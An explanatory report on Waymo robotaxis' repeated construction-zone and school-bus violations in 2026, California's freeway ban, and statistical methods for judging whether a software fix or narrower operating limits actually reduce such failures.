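The dates up to June come from NHTSA. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) says the return to freeways began in Phoenix on 29 July, which may be the date passengers could use them again. The counts for October and November come from Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn events.

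The June remedy included new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them priority over other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let remote staff help more. The autumn entries show that these changes were not enough, but the causes are not public.

California's order also cited a car on Interstate 280 that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Several officers had to block it with their cars. The state's DMV will lift the ban only when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere, although the order doesn't apply in Phoenix,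 Miami or Austin. It still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

The entries came in clusters: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so seven entries on one day may amount to a single failure. A quiet August and September was therefore little evidence of safety unless the cars had met many difficult closures. To guard against repeats, the operator can route every other car away from a stretch of road as soon as one car enters a closed lane there.

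### Testing whether a fix works

Before writing a fix, engineers should sort the incidents by cause. If 12 of 19 violations come from one defect, fixing that defect completely still leaves seven. They should then replay each incident with the old software. If the old version does not fail in the replay, a pass by the new version doesn't show that the fix worked.

The new version also has to pass variations of each incident, with different traffic, lighting and types of bus. Engineers can use a parking lot to check whether cars recognise a bus's flashing lights, but it is hard to recreate a street there where other drivers are passing the bus or where the car calculates that it is blocking the way. They should also rerun the tests for every other rule, because a change to something else caused the school-bus defect.

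Next, before seeing the results, the operator should decide how much driving without violations will count as success. At Austin's earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, a fix that did nothing would still produce a clean week 22% of the time (e^(−1.5)) and two clean weeks in a row 5% of the time. Two clean weeks would therefore show only that the fix probably did something. Showing a tenfold improvement, to 0.15 violations a week, takes 3 / 0.15 = 20 clean school weeks by the 3/n bound.

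The count should also come from more than one source. Suppose a fleet's own monitoring finds 12 violations, bus cameras find 20, and 8 appear on both lists. The cameras caught 8 of the fleet's 12, so their 20 are probably about two thirds of the total, which would be about 30. The two lists together contain 24 violations, so both sources probably missed about six. This estimate assumes that the two sources miss violations independently. If both tend to miss them in the dark, the true total is higher.

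### When to narrow the operating conditions instead

A software fix takes weeks to write and longer to validate. If the failure could kill someone, the operator should keep its machines out of the dangerous conditions in the meantime. This works only if the operator can reliably identify those conditions in advance.

Waymo has had trouble with restrictions that depend on predicting where a hazard will be. After the flooded-road incident in April, it added weather limits and changed its maps, but in May it had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. Its 6 November restriction on freeway closures failed within three days. Leaving the freeways altogether requires no such prediction, because a map reliably shows which roads are freeways.

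Restricting the service can lead to more injuries if passengers switch to cars with human drivers. By Waymo's figures, moving a million miles from its cars to average human drivers would add about three injury crashes. That is an argument against stopping the service for eight hours every school day, but Waymo could instead have asked the district for its bus routes and kept its cars off those streets when buses were due. The argument does not apply to freeways, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes them.

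California's 2026 rules also let local emergency officials restrict where automated vehicles operate by declaring a temporary zone that the vehicles must leave and not enter, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

When an operator widens the conditions again, it should treat the change as a new release, with supervised driving first and then a small number of driverless cars.

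### Low crash rates and repeated violations

Waymo's cars crash much less than human drivers but have repeatedly broken the same traffic rules. Both can be true because most violations do not end in a crash. If one in 10,000 illegal passes of a school bus injured a child, 100 such passes would cause 0.01 injuries on average, far too few to notice among about 183 injury crashes.

Waymo's advantage also seems to come largely from paying constant attention and obeying traffic lights, which help prevent the most common crashes. Its failures around buses and roadworks involve unusual situations where the software has to work out which rule applies. According to Scripps News, a CNN analysis found hundreds of alleged incidents of this sort, including driving into oncoming traffic and ignoring emergency road closures. Waymo called them largely isolated, and they are a tiny share of its driving, which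 exceeds half a million trips a week.

In its recall report, Waymo argued that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That is true of a child the sensors can detect, but a child walking out from in front of the bus may be hidden until the last moment, as the girl in Santa Monica was behind a parked SUV. The law requires everyone to stop so that the child's safety doesn't depend on a driver or car reacting in time.

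Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) reports that Austin issued more than 7,000 citations, while Waymo received 24. Without knowing how often each group encountered a stopped bus, we can't tell which had the higher violation rate. But about 98% of the drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, whereas Waymo's cars, which share one system, continued to pass buses illegally after the system was corrected.

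A low average crash rate does not make a failure that the software repeats acceptable. An assessor should set a separate limit on violations of each rule that protects people who cannot protect themselves, such as children at a bus stop or workers behind cones. California's regulator made a similar distinction in November when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them continue on surface streets.
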